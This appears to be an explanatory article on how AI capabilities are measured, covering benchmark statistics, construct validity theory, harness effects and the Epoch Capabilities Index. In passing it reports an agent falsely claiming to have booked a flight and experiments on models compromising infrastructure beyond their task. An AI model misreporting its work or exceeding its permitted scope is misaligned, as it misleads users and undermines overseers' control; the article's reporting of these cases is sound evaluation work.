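# Measuring the Cognitive Abilities of Individual AI Models as Evidence of What They Can Do

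## What it means to measure what a model can do

Capability evaluation means giving an artificial intelligence (AI) model tasks and recording the results to find out what it can do. A model here is a trained neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusted using large amounts of data. No programmer specified its abilities in advance, so its developers have to discover them afterwards, as do the regulators, companies and researchers who depend on it. Evaluators usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item.

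Suppose a language model takes a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems and gets 400 of them right. Its score is 80%. People draw at least four claims from that number, and each needs more evidence than the one above it:

1. The model answered 80% of these items correctly.
2. It would answer about 80% of similar items correctly.
3. It can do mathematics.
4. It could do a job that needs mathematics.

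The score by itself shows only how the model did on these 500 items. Extending it to similar items adds sampling uncertainty, because the benchmark could have contained 500 other problems of the same sort. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", the score on the fixed set, from "generalized accuracy", the score to expect across the wider population of such questions. Generalized accuracy has the larger margin of error. For the model above, the simplest estimate of the standard error is the standard deviation of the item results (0.4) divided by the square root of the number of items, which gives 0.018 and a 95% interval of roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set without enough evidence to conclude that they differ on the wider population.

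The claim "It can do mathematics" goes further, covering problems in other formats, other wording and other branches of the subject. Researchers often infer this from a score without comment, as Kearns (2025) complains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns also cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed scores drastically. If a model's score drops when only the names change, its success depended on something narrower than the ability to do arithmetic.

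Doing a job requires even more. An accountant, for example, has to work out which problem needs solving, collect the figures and notice when one of them is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the weak link between results on tests before release and usefulness or risk in real settings.

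### How a language model produces an answer

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024), a philosophical study of evaluation practice, describes how a language model produces an answer. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a score as a candidate for the next token. Other software converts the scores into probabilities and typically draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text, and so on until the answer is complete.

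The random draw is the main reason why the same prompt can give different answers. A token with score $z_i$ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the developer or evaluator chooses. Say that after "23 + 34 =" only two tokens are in contention, "57" with a score of 4 and "56" with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1 the model outputs the right sum 88% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 98%, and at 2 it is 73%. The network is the same in all three cases. An evaluator can also have the software take the top-scoring token every time, which removes the draw, though it may then test the model under a setting that few users ever meet.

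Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The model samples each token in those steps, so two runs can diverge at thousands of points in a long solution.

An agent is a model that can also act, because software called a harness or scaffold connects it to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a memory store. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, defines a harness as the software that determines what the model sees, how to execute its actions, and when to stop. The model outputs a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats over many turns. Early mistakes carry forward because each action changes the situation for later steps. Scoring changes too, because an agent's final message may be false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026)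 gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when no reservation exists, so the grader has to check the airline's database.

### Capability, performance and propensity

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". For a language model, these conditions include the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in it, the number of attempts, the amount of computation allowed, and the tools available. A claim that a model can solve certain problems is incomplete unless it specifies these conditions.

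A performance is what happens on one occasion, and it can understate or overstate what someone can do. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man named Kevin who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He might get some wrong in a badly lit room without having lost the ability. He might also get every vase right because he has already seen them all with their labels, in which case his perfect record is evidence of memory rather than of an ability to spot forgeries.

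Their definition is meant to handle both cases. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would consistently succeed when it "tries", a word they put in quotation marks because they attribute no intentions to the model. More exactly, under some set of background conditions, the model's output must succeed on the relevant tasks whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model was aiming at the task. They offer a behavioural test of that explanation. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and changing "+" to "plus" should not. If an instruction before the question tells the model to output 57 whatever comes next, the answer is still correct, but it stays at 57 when 23 becomes 24, so it is no evidence that the model can add. Memorised benchmark answers fail in a similar way once the evaluator alters the items.

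The definition is easy to satisfy because one favourable set of conditions is enough, so a run of failures never conclusively proves that a capability is missing. It also requires evaluators to discard outputs on which the model was not "trying", which could let them discard inconvenient failures. Harding and Sharadin therefore want evaluators to specify the test in advance, and they distrust results when the remaining cases cover only a narrow range.

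*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) stays closer to observed behaviour. It treats capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar items, and a single failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The two accounts differ on a model that fails with a plain prompt but succeeds with a better one. Harding and Sharadin would credit it with the capability, whereas the other approach would record a different pattern under each prompt. For most practical purposes this difference matters less than it seems, because if capability means success across a range of tasks under stated conditions, both results can be valid when each is reported with its prompt.

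What a model can do also differs from its propensity, or what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance is the best bet. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, though both may be able to calculate the averages. On the paper's account, more capability never hurts, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak for the task. Its statistical model therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper limit, and an AI model is likely to succeed only if its propensity falls between them.

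To test the method, they pushed six families of models towards and away from four tendencies, including risk aversion. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted better than either did alone. They had deliberately made the questions easy so that ability would not interfere. The method can evidently detect induced tendencies, but it is less certain how well it detects those a model shows without being pushed.

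Propensities also depend on conditions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments on how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure outside the scope of its task. The measured propensity could be less than a hundredth as high under the commercial product's harness and instructions as in the research set-up.

### Reliability and construct validity

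A kitchen scale that shows 980 grams, then 1,060, then 910 for the same bag of flour has low reliability, because repeating the measurement does not give the same result. People also call a model reliable when it succeeds consistently, but that use of the word describes the model rather than the test.

An inconsistent model is hard to measure with a single trial. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 75% of attempts. One trial records only a pass or a fail, so it can't show that rate. Anthropic calculates that if the agent makes three independent attempts, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. A results table could therefore list the same agent on the same task at 42%, 75% or 98%, depending on what the evaluator chose to measure. The lowest figure is the most relevant for a customer who needs the right answer every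 time, while the highest is more useful to a programmer who can check several solutions and keep one.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. If a teacher dictates a spelling test in a noisy hall, the children at the back may do badly every time they take it. The results would be repeatable, but they would partly measure hearing. Similarly, a mathematics benchmark made of long word problems partly measures reading, and one whose answers have leaked into the training data partly measures memory.

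Repeating a flawed test does not make it more valid. Kearns suggests that using many separate benchmarks could work better, since their individual faults should average out. This holds if the faults are unrelated. If ten mathematics benchmarks all draw on problems that were on the web before the model was trained, averaging their scores does not remove the error they share.

### Model and system

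A system is a model together with its instructions, tools and surrounding software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. What is true of one can be false of the other. If a developer puts a perfect filter around a model that can write malware, the system can no longer supply malware, but on Harding and Sharadin's account the model keeps the general ability.

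What counts as part of the model is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as the function that turns tokens into scores, and treat even the random sampling of tokens as a background condition. Their rule of thumb is that anything that stays fixed across every evaluation may as well count as part of the model.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which proposes a way of comparing AI systems with people across ten mental faculties, Google DeepMind researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favor testing the whole system. They argue that isolating the core model is becoming impractical, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work inside and the parts may be hard to separate. They also argue that isolation is less and less informative, because people will use the model with its tools. Their last argument, that the human brain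 has interconnected modules too, is weaker than the others because a developer can quickly replace a model's harness, while a person's modules are part of the person.

This approach also has a drawback, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. The ability attributed to a model depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A history quiz no longer tests memory if the system can search the web. Burnell and colleagues recommend that the people used for comparison at least have the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz still doesn't test memory.

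Researchers disagree about how much the harness affects an agent's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, scored 45.9% on a software engineering benchmark under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own Claude Code. For some models the reported swings approach 48 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) is more sceptical. It cites a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. It also cites a harness whose score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when a complete adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark, replaced a bare-bones one, so some very large gaps may come from a bad connection. Few comparisons include reruns of the same model in the same harness, which are needed to tell a harness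 effect from chance. The paper still finds real effects for particular pairings of model and harness, but the same harness can raise one model's score and lower another's, so subtracting a standard harness bonus would not work. An agent's score measures the model and harness together, and a claim about the model alone needs results from several harnesses or a comparison in which every model ran in the same one.

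Whether an evaluator tests the model or the system, the evidence comes in four forms. Benchmark scores count successes on a fixed set of items. Ability estimates place a model on a scale of capability based on its pattern of successes and failures. Controlled experiments, many borrowed from psychology, change one feature of a task at a time to find out what success depends on. For internal readings, researchers look for information in the network's activity while it processes a task, often with a probe, a simple classifier trained for the purpose.

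## What a benchmark score shows about a capability

An average score depends on the items as much as on the model. Suppose the model that got 400 of 500 mathematics problems right solved 380 of 400 routine exercises (95%) and 20 of 100 competition problems (20%), for an overall score of 80%. The benchmark's makers then add 300 competition problems because the test has become too easy for the best models. The unchanged model solves 20% of the new problems too, so its score drops to 460 out of 800, or 57.5%.

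The score is a weighted average:

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's success rate on items of kind $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of the benchmark made up of those items. The success rates depend on the model and the test conditions, but the benchmark's makers choose the weights, and their choice can determine which of two models scores higher. A second model that solves 85% of the exercises and 50% of the competition problems scores 78% on the original benchmark, two points behind the first. On the enlarged benchmark it scores 67.5%, ten points ahead. Which model is better at mathematics therefore depends on what mix of problems one cares about.

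Benchmark makers often use whatever mix of items is easiest to get. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 12.3% took their items only from readily accessible datasets, while another 27.0% did so in part. One of its examples is AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without calculators. The problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so an AIME score is a poor guide to how a model handles large numbers.

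Separate success rates for exercises and competition problems would deal with the mix, but they would not show that either kind of problem measures mathematical ability. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways a test can fail to measure the intended ability. It can leave out important parts of the ability, as a reasoning benchmark made only of logic puzzles leaves out planning. Its scores can also partly reflect something else, as marks in a history exam written in difficult prose partly reflect reading skill. Similarly, if a benchmark rejects right answers in the wrong format, a language model's score partly reflects how well it follows the format.

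### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists use the word "construct" for an attribute, such as intelligence or anxiety, that can't be measured directly the way height can. They have to infer it from test results, and they have argued for seventy years about what makes such a test valid. The argument matters for AI whenever someone uses a score to claim that a model has an ability such as reasoning, for example, if a model gets 90% on a benchmark of logic puzzles and its developer announces that it can reason.

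Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argue in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the system of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. In their example, scores on a test that may measure proneness to anxiety correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relation.) Ambitious students might sweat too, so this result alone doesn't settle what the test measures. But the scores also correlate at 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, a pattern that fits anxiety but not ambition.

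On this account, the developer must first predict which abilities should correlate with reasoning and which should not. The developer might predict that reasoning correlates with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, but not with emotional intelligence. Models that do well on the logic puzzles should then do well on memory tasks, but no better than other models on tests of emotional intelligence. If the results match these predictions, the developer may keep the claim. Cronbach and Meehl add that researchers adopt a construct without ever demonstrating that it is correct.

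Messick holds that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, rather than of the test itself. The history exam with difficult prose is a poor measure of historical knowledge, but the same marks may be a good way to choose people for a job that needs both history and reading. Michael Kane, a later theorist of testing, refined this approach. In his version, the developer's announcement involves several separate claims: that the model would solve other logic puzzles, that it would notice a gap in a legal argument, and that a firm could let it check contracts. Each needs its own evidence, and the claim about puzzles could be true even if the one about contracts is false. Messick also treats the consequences of using a score as evidence about validity. If the firm lost money because the benchmark left out an important part of reasoning, the loss would be evidence against the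 developer's interpretation of the score.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that for a test to be valid, the attribute it measures must exist, and differences in that attribute must cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions because heat exists and makes the mercury expand. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, distinguishes validity, which a test either has or lacks, from validation, the research people do to find out whether a test is valid. For the developer's claim to hold, these models must have an attribute that the word "reasoning" refers to, and having more of it must cause higher scores. A high correlation with other reasoning benchmarks would not be enough. Borsboom and colleagues recommend studying how the attribute produces the score, which for a language model means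 finding out how it gets from a puzzle to an answer.

### Freiesleben's argument for the network

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues that research on language models should follow Cronbach and Meehl. He objects to Borsboom's view because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble it. Researchers who study the inside of networks have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but he sees no convincing equivalent for reasoning as a whole. Still, he thinks it would go too far to conclude, as a strict follower of Borsboom could, that benchmarks do not measure capabilities at all. His reason is that people use the language of capabilities to describe and predict what models do, and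 it can serve that purpose whatever is inside them.

He argues that Messick and Kane explain how to defend a conclusion about reasoning but give little help in saying what reasoning is. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

Freiesleben proposes to start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an account of human mental abilities. It treats reasoning as a broad ability made up of narrow tasks, such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms. Working memory is another broad ability, and the theory uses a higher-level general factor to explain why the broad abilities correlate. Researchers would write down this network of abilities, build a benchmark for each narrow task, and combine the results into a weighted reasoning score. They would then check whether that score correlates with other abilities as the theory predicts, and revise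 the benchmarks or the network if it does not. He concedes that reasoning may occupy a different place among a language model's abilities than among a person's. Starting from the human theory at least keeps the word "reasoning" close to what most people mean by it.

Borsboom's best reply is that such networks are too loose to pick out any one thing. He argues that many things besides intelligence rise with general knowledge and fall with criminal behaviour. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks are thin because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas researchers can easily run more benchmarks on the same model. But more data would not meet Borsboom's other objection, which is that he cannot see how a test could measure an attitude if attitudes do not exist. By the same reasoning, researchers who lack evidence that reasoning exists in a model should hold back the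 claim that a benchmark measures it, rather than lower the standard for measurement. Borsboom also does not accept usefulness as a substitute, because the Wechsler intelligence test can be useful in ways that have no bearing on whether it measures intelligence.

Messick and Kane could instead reply that their approach already has room for the network. Messick uses patterns of correlation as evidence for what a score means, and describes the consequences of testing as part of the construct's network. Their approach also covers claims that need no network. A firm that wants to know whether a model can complete tax returns can test it on a fair sample of them, without a theory of reasoning. Freiesleben partly agrees, saying that the network account would benefit from Messick and Kane's ideas once researchers consider the legal and ethical uses of scores.

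Freiesleben's argument is good advice for anyone who wants to use a word like "reasoning". A benchmark can't count for or against the claim that a model can reason until someone has said what else that claim implies, and a network is a good way to say it. But the argument doesn't show that every claim about a capability needs a network, as the tax returns example illustrates, or that a network is sufficient, since two different attributes could have the same correlations. Freiesleben treats a match between theory and correlations as necessary where a causal structure exists, and as only partial support for using such words where there is no such structure.

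The correlations in a network describe how models differ from each other, so they are also limited as evidence about one particular model. Borsboom points out that an attribute can explain differences between individuals without being a cause inside each of them. A well-confirmed network could therefore show that some models reason better than others without showing how any one of them reaches its answers. Borsboom's demand for a cause is more useful for answering that question.

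### Convergent, discriminant and criterion evidence

Researchers draw on much the same kinds of evidence whichever account they prefer. Content evidence comes from the test items, which should be a fair sample of what the claim covers. If the claim is about reasoning, the items would include deduction, induction and planning as well as logic puzzles. The other kinds of evidence come from comparing scores.

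Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same thing. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. For the claim about reasoning, benchmarks of syllogisms, number sequences and planning, built by different people, should put models in roughly the same order, but they may not. *BenchBrowser* (2026) compares the rankings of eight models on benchmarks and on alternative sets of items for the same use. Some sets preserve the ranking and others partly reverse it. Cronbach and Meehl note that one cannot tell from such a disagreement whether the fault lies in one test, in the other, or in the idea that both measure a single ability.

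Discriminant evidence shows that a test's scores are unrelated, or less closely related, to measures of different abilities. Kearns argues that if MATH scores correlate as strongly with scores on geography trivia as with scores on FrontierMath, they give no grounds for speaking of mathematical ability rather than a general tendency to do well on benchmarks. Cronbach and Meehl show how to quantify the problem. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the consistent variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity.

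Benchmarks for language models usually correlate far more strongly than that. Kearns reports average correlations of 0.56 in an analysis of 29 models by Burnell and others, and of 0.73 in an analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac. A correlation of 0.73 between a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark would mean an irrelevant share of at least 53%, but only if reasoning were defined as independent of knowledge. Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory predicts that mental abilities correlate, so a strong correlation alone does not show that a benchmark measures the wrong ability. A better test is whether reasoning benchmarks correlate more strongly with each other than with other benchmarks.

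Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks mostly do not measure separate abilities, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings, and grouped them by what their makers said they measured. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another. The researchers also tested whether a statistical model predicted answers to individual items better when it gave each AI model a separate ability for each of two benchmarks instead of one ability for both. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities raised AUROC by only 0.011 when one benchmark was for reasoning and the other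 for knowledge, slightly less than the 0.016 gain when both were for reasoning.

The method can find a difference where one exists. Some safety benchmarks check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others check whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. For pairs with one benchmark of each kind, treating the abilities as separate improved prediction by 0.062.

Desai and colleagues also found that, among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer and scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). If two multiple-choice reasoning tests rank models alike, that is therefore weaker evidence that both measure reasoning than if a multiple-choice test and a free-response test did.

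Some benchmarks designed to measure something else may actually measure reasoning. In one item from BBQ, a social bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Consistent with this, model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

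These results do not prove that language models lack a distinct ability to reason. The groups were broad, because the papers that introduced the benchmarks were often vague about what they measured, and Desai and colleagues did not first remove the effect of a general ability that may raise scores on everything. The results do weaken Freiesleben's answer to Borsboom, since easy testing has produced many correlations without yet identifying reasoning as a distinct ability. However, the benchmarks' many makers had not agreed on a network in advance, so Freiesleben's own proposal has not yet been properly tested.

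Criterion evidence compares the score with an outcome that people care about. Freiesleben's example is choosing a model to fill in tax forms because it has a high reasoning score. To test whether the score is a good basis for that choice, a researcher could have twenty models complete the same returns, ask accountants to mark them, and see whether the models with better reasoning scores get better marks. The accountants' marks would need scrutiny too. Cronbach and Meehl recall that early intelligence tests gained acceptance partly because they agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils, but that by 1955, when the two conflicted, psychologists would trust the test and ask what had distorted the teachers' judgment. Even a strong correlation between scores and marks would justify only using the score to choose a model for tax work. It would not show that the benchmark measured reasoning,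 because a test of tax law might predict the marks just as well.

### How often benchmark makers supply the evidence

The review by Bean and colleagues gives an idea of how many benchmarks come with evidence of this sort. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for some conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189 papers, which they screened down to 522 using the language model GPT-4o mini. A team of 29 experts then read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark of what models can do, and recorded how each benchmark defined, tested and scored its subject.

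Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities, which convergent evidence requires. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

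These figures involve a good deal of judgment. Two experts coded each of 46 papers, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything published since 2024. The coding is unlikely to have produced a gap as wide as the one in statistical testing, but small differences between the percentages mean little.

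Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for test items leaking into training data (contamination), use statistics to compare models, study the errors models make and explain why the benchmark is valid. Some of these steps take little work. For instance, if a benchmark requires a strict answer format, its makers can test that skill separately or let the model try again, so that a formatting mistake does not count as a failure of reasoning.

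Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems whose makers described it as a probe of informal reasoning. Solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, so they suggest rating how much each problem relies on each skill, and letting models answer with an expression such as "12 × 7 + 5" that the scoring software calculates. They also suggest adding reworded questions and a set of unpublished ones, because models have done significantly worse on newly written problems of the same type. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but that anyone who treats its scores as evidence of logical reasoning needs to explain how the scores support that claim.

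## Estimating ability by comparing many models

If one model scores 60% on a benchmark and another scores 40% on a different benchmark, the scores don't show which model is better, because the second benchmark may be harder. Most comparisons between language models have this problem because developers test new models on the benchmarks that are popular at the time, and older benchmarks become saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the maximum that their results no longer separate them. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, addresses this problem by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together, from the pattern of results.

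### From a table of scores to abilities

The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. A cell contains a score if someone has run that model on that benchmark, and is otherwise empty. The method gives each model one number, its ability, and gives each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope. It assumes that these numbers produce the scores through a logistic formula:

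$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{slope}\,\times\,(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A more able model should score higher, and the slope determines how much higher. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores in the table.

This method can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose one benchmark is easy and another is hard, each with a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one. Model B scores 73% on it, which by the formula puts B 10 points above A. B scores only 27% on the hard benchmark, so its difficulty is 10 points above B. Model C has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 20 points above A. A and C can be compared only through B's scores. If B had scored 50% on the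 hard benchmark instead of 27%, C would be only 10 points above A, with no change in C's own result.

In education, the columns are usually single questions, and the formula gives the probability of a right answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has also applied the formula to language models question by question. When the columns are whole benchmarks, the slope depends on how much a benchmark's items differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can solve one can solve most of the others, and scores rise steeply over a narrow range of ability.

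Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
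| Ability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Between abilities of 140 and 150, the predicted score rises by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI separates models in this range much better. This advantage disappears for stronger models. At abilities of 165 and 175, the formula gives scores of 83% and 91% on WeirdML, but 98.4% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, a difference that a few mislabelled answers could hide. A benchmark is therefore most informative about models whose ability is near its difficulty, and one with a shallow slope remains useful over a wider range.

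### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known use of this formula for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of the table. The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Included benchmarks*). Its highest value as of November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

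The number 174 has no meaning by itself, because the formula depends only on differences between ability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would halving them all and doubling the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes two points by convention, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these values are fixed, the two anchor models have no margin of error on the scale. Any uncertainty about their abilities becomes part of the uncertainty about everything else, since another model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors.

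Epoch changed how it calculates these intervals in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) includes better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparison between models among its reasons for the change. The older method looked for the single best set of abilities, difficulties and slopes. The Bayesian method starts from broad assumptions about what values are possible, then draws thousands of sets of values in proportion to how plausible they are given the scores. A model's ECI is its average ability across these draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Since every draw contains an ability for every model, an analyst can also count how often one model's ability is higher than another's.

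Intervals on this scale can be a few points wide. Before the change, Epoch AI put OpenAI's o1 at 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably had the higher ability, but the intervals overlap, so the evidence was not overwhelming. The intervals are also calculated on the assumption that the formula is right, so they account for noisy scores but not for the possibility that a single ability is the wrong way to describe these models.

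The method estimates abilities and difficulties from the filled cells alone, without counting a missing score as zero or replacing it with an average. The formula can then predict what the missing score would have been. But this works only if the filled cells contain enough information. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end are of little use for estimating a model's ability. A benchmark's difficulty can be hard to estimate even when some models have been tested on it. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well so far.

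Some scores may be missing because developers chose to publish only flattering results, in which case the missing scores would tend to be lower than the formula predicts. Epoch reduces this problem by running models itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. Before the fit, it also rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and it adjusts for known errors in a benchmark. For example, an early version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the items in its first three tiers, so the highest attainable score was 57%, and a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. If a model has results at several settings, Epoch keeps the best one for each benchmark, so the index estimates what a model can do under favourable settings, which may be better than its ordinary performance.

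The Bayesian method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticized this adjustment, pointing out that the choice of values affects the index. The choice could matter because the curve never reaches 100%, and small differences in score near the top correspond to large differences in ability. With ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% corresponds to an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% to one 44 points above it. The other scores and the assumed noise limit how far such a result moves a model's estimate.

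### How many abilities the scores reflect

Ho and colleagues assume that one number can represent a model's capability. They say this is not literally true, but they chose it because it was the simplest assumption to test. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula did fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation. But its errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images as well as text.

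Factor analysis is a way to find out how many abilities a table of scores requires. Psychologists developed it after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In its simplest form, a model's score on benchmark $i$, measured as a distance from the average, is

$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i$$

where $f$ is the model's standing on an unobserved factor that affects every benchmark. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly benchmark $i$ depends on that factor, and $e_i$ covers everything peculiar to the benchmark, including noise. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and nothing else in common, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A researcher can check all the pairs in this way. If the mathematics benchmarks correlate with one another more strongly than their loadings imply, one factor is not enough, and the researcher adds another.

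Principal component analysis, a similar technique, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, then a second sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Unlike factor analysis, it has no separate term for error, so a benchmark's formatting quirks can affect the components. With either technique, researchers often decide how many dimensions to keep by comparing them with the dimensions found in random data of the same size, which is called parallel analysis.

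*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes that such an analysis might find. The first is that each benchmark measures a separate ability, unrelated to the rest, an assumption the paper attributes to many leaderboards. The second is that one general ability explains everything the benchmarks have in common. The evidence is much closer to the second.

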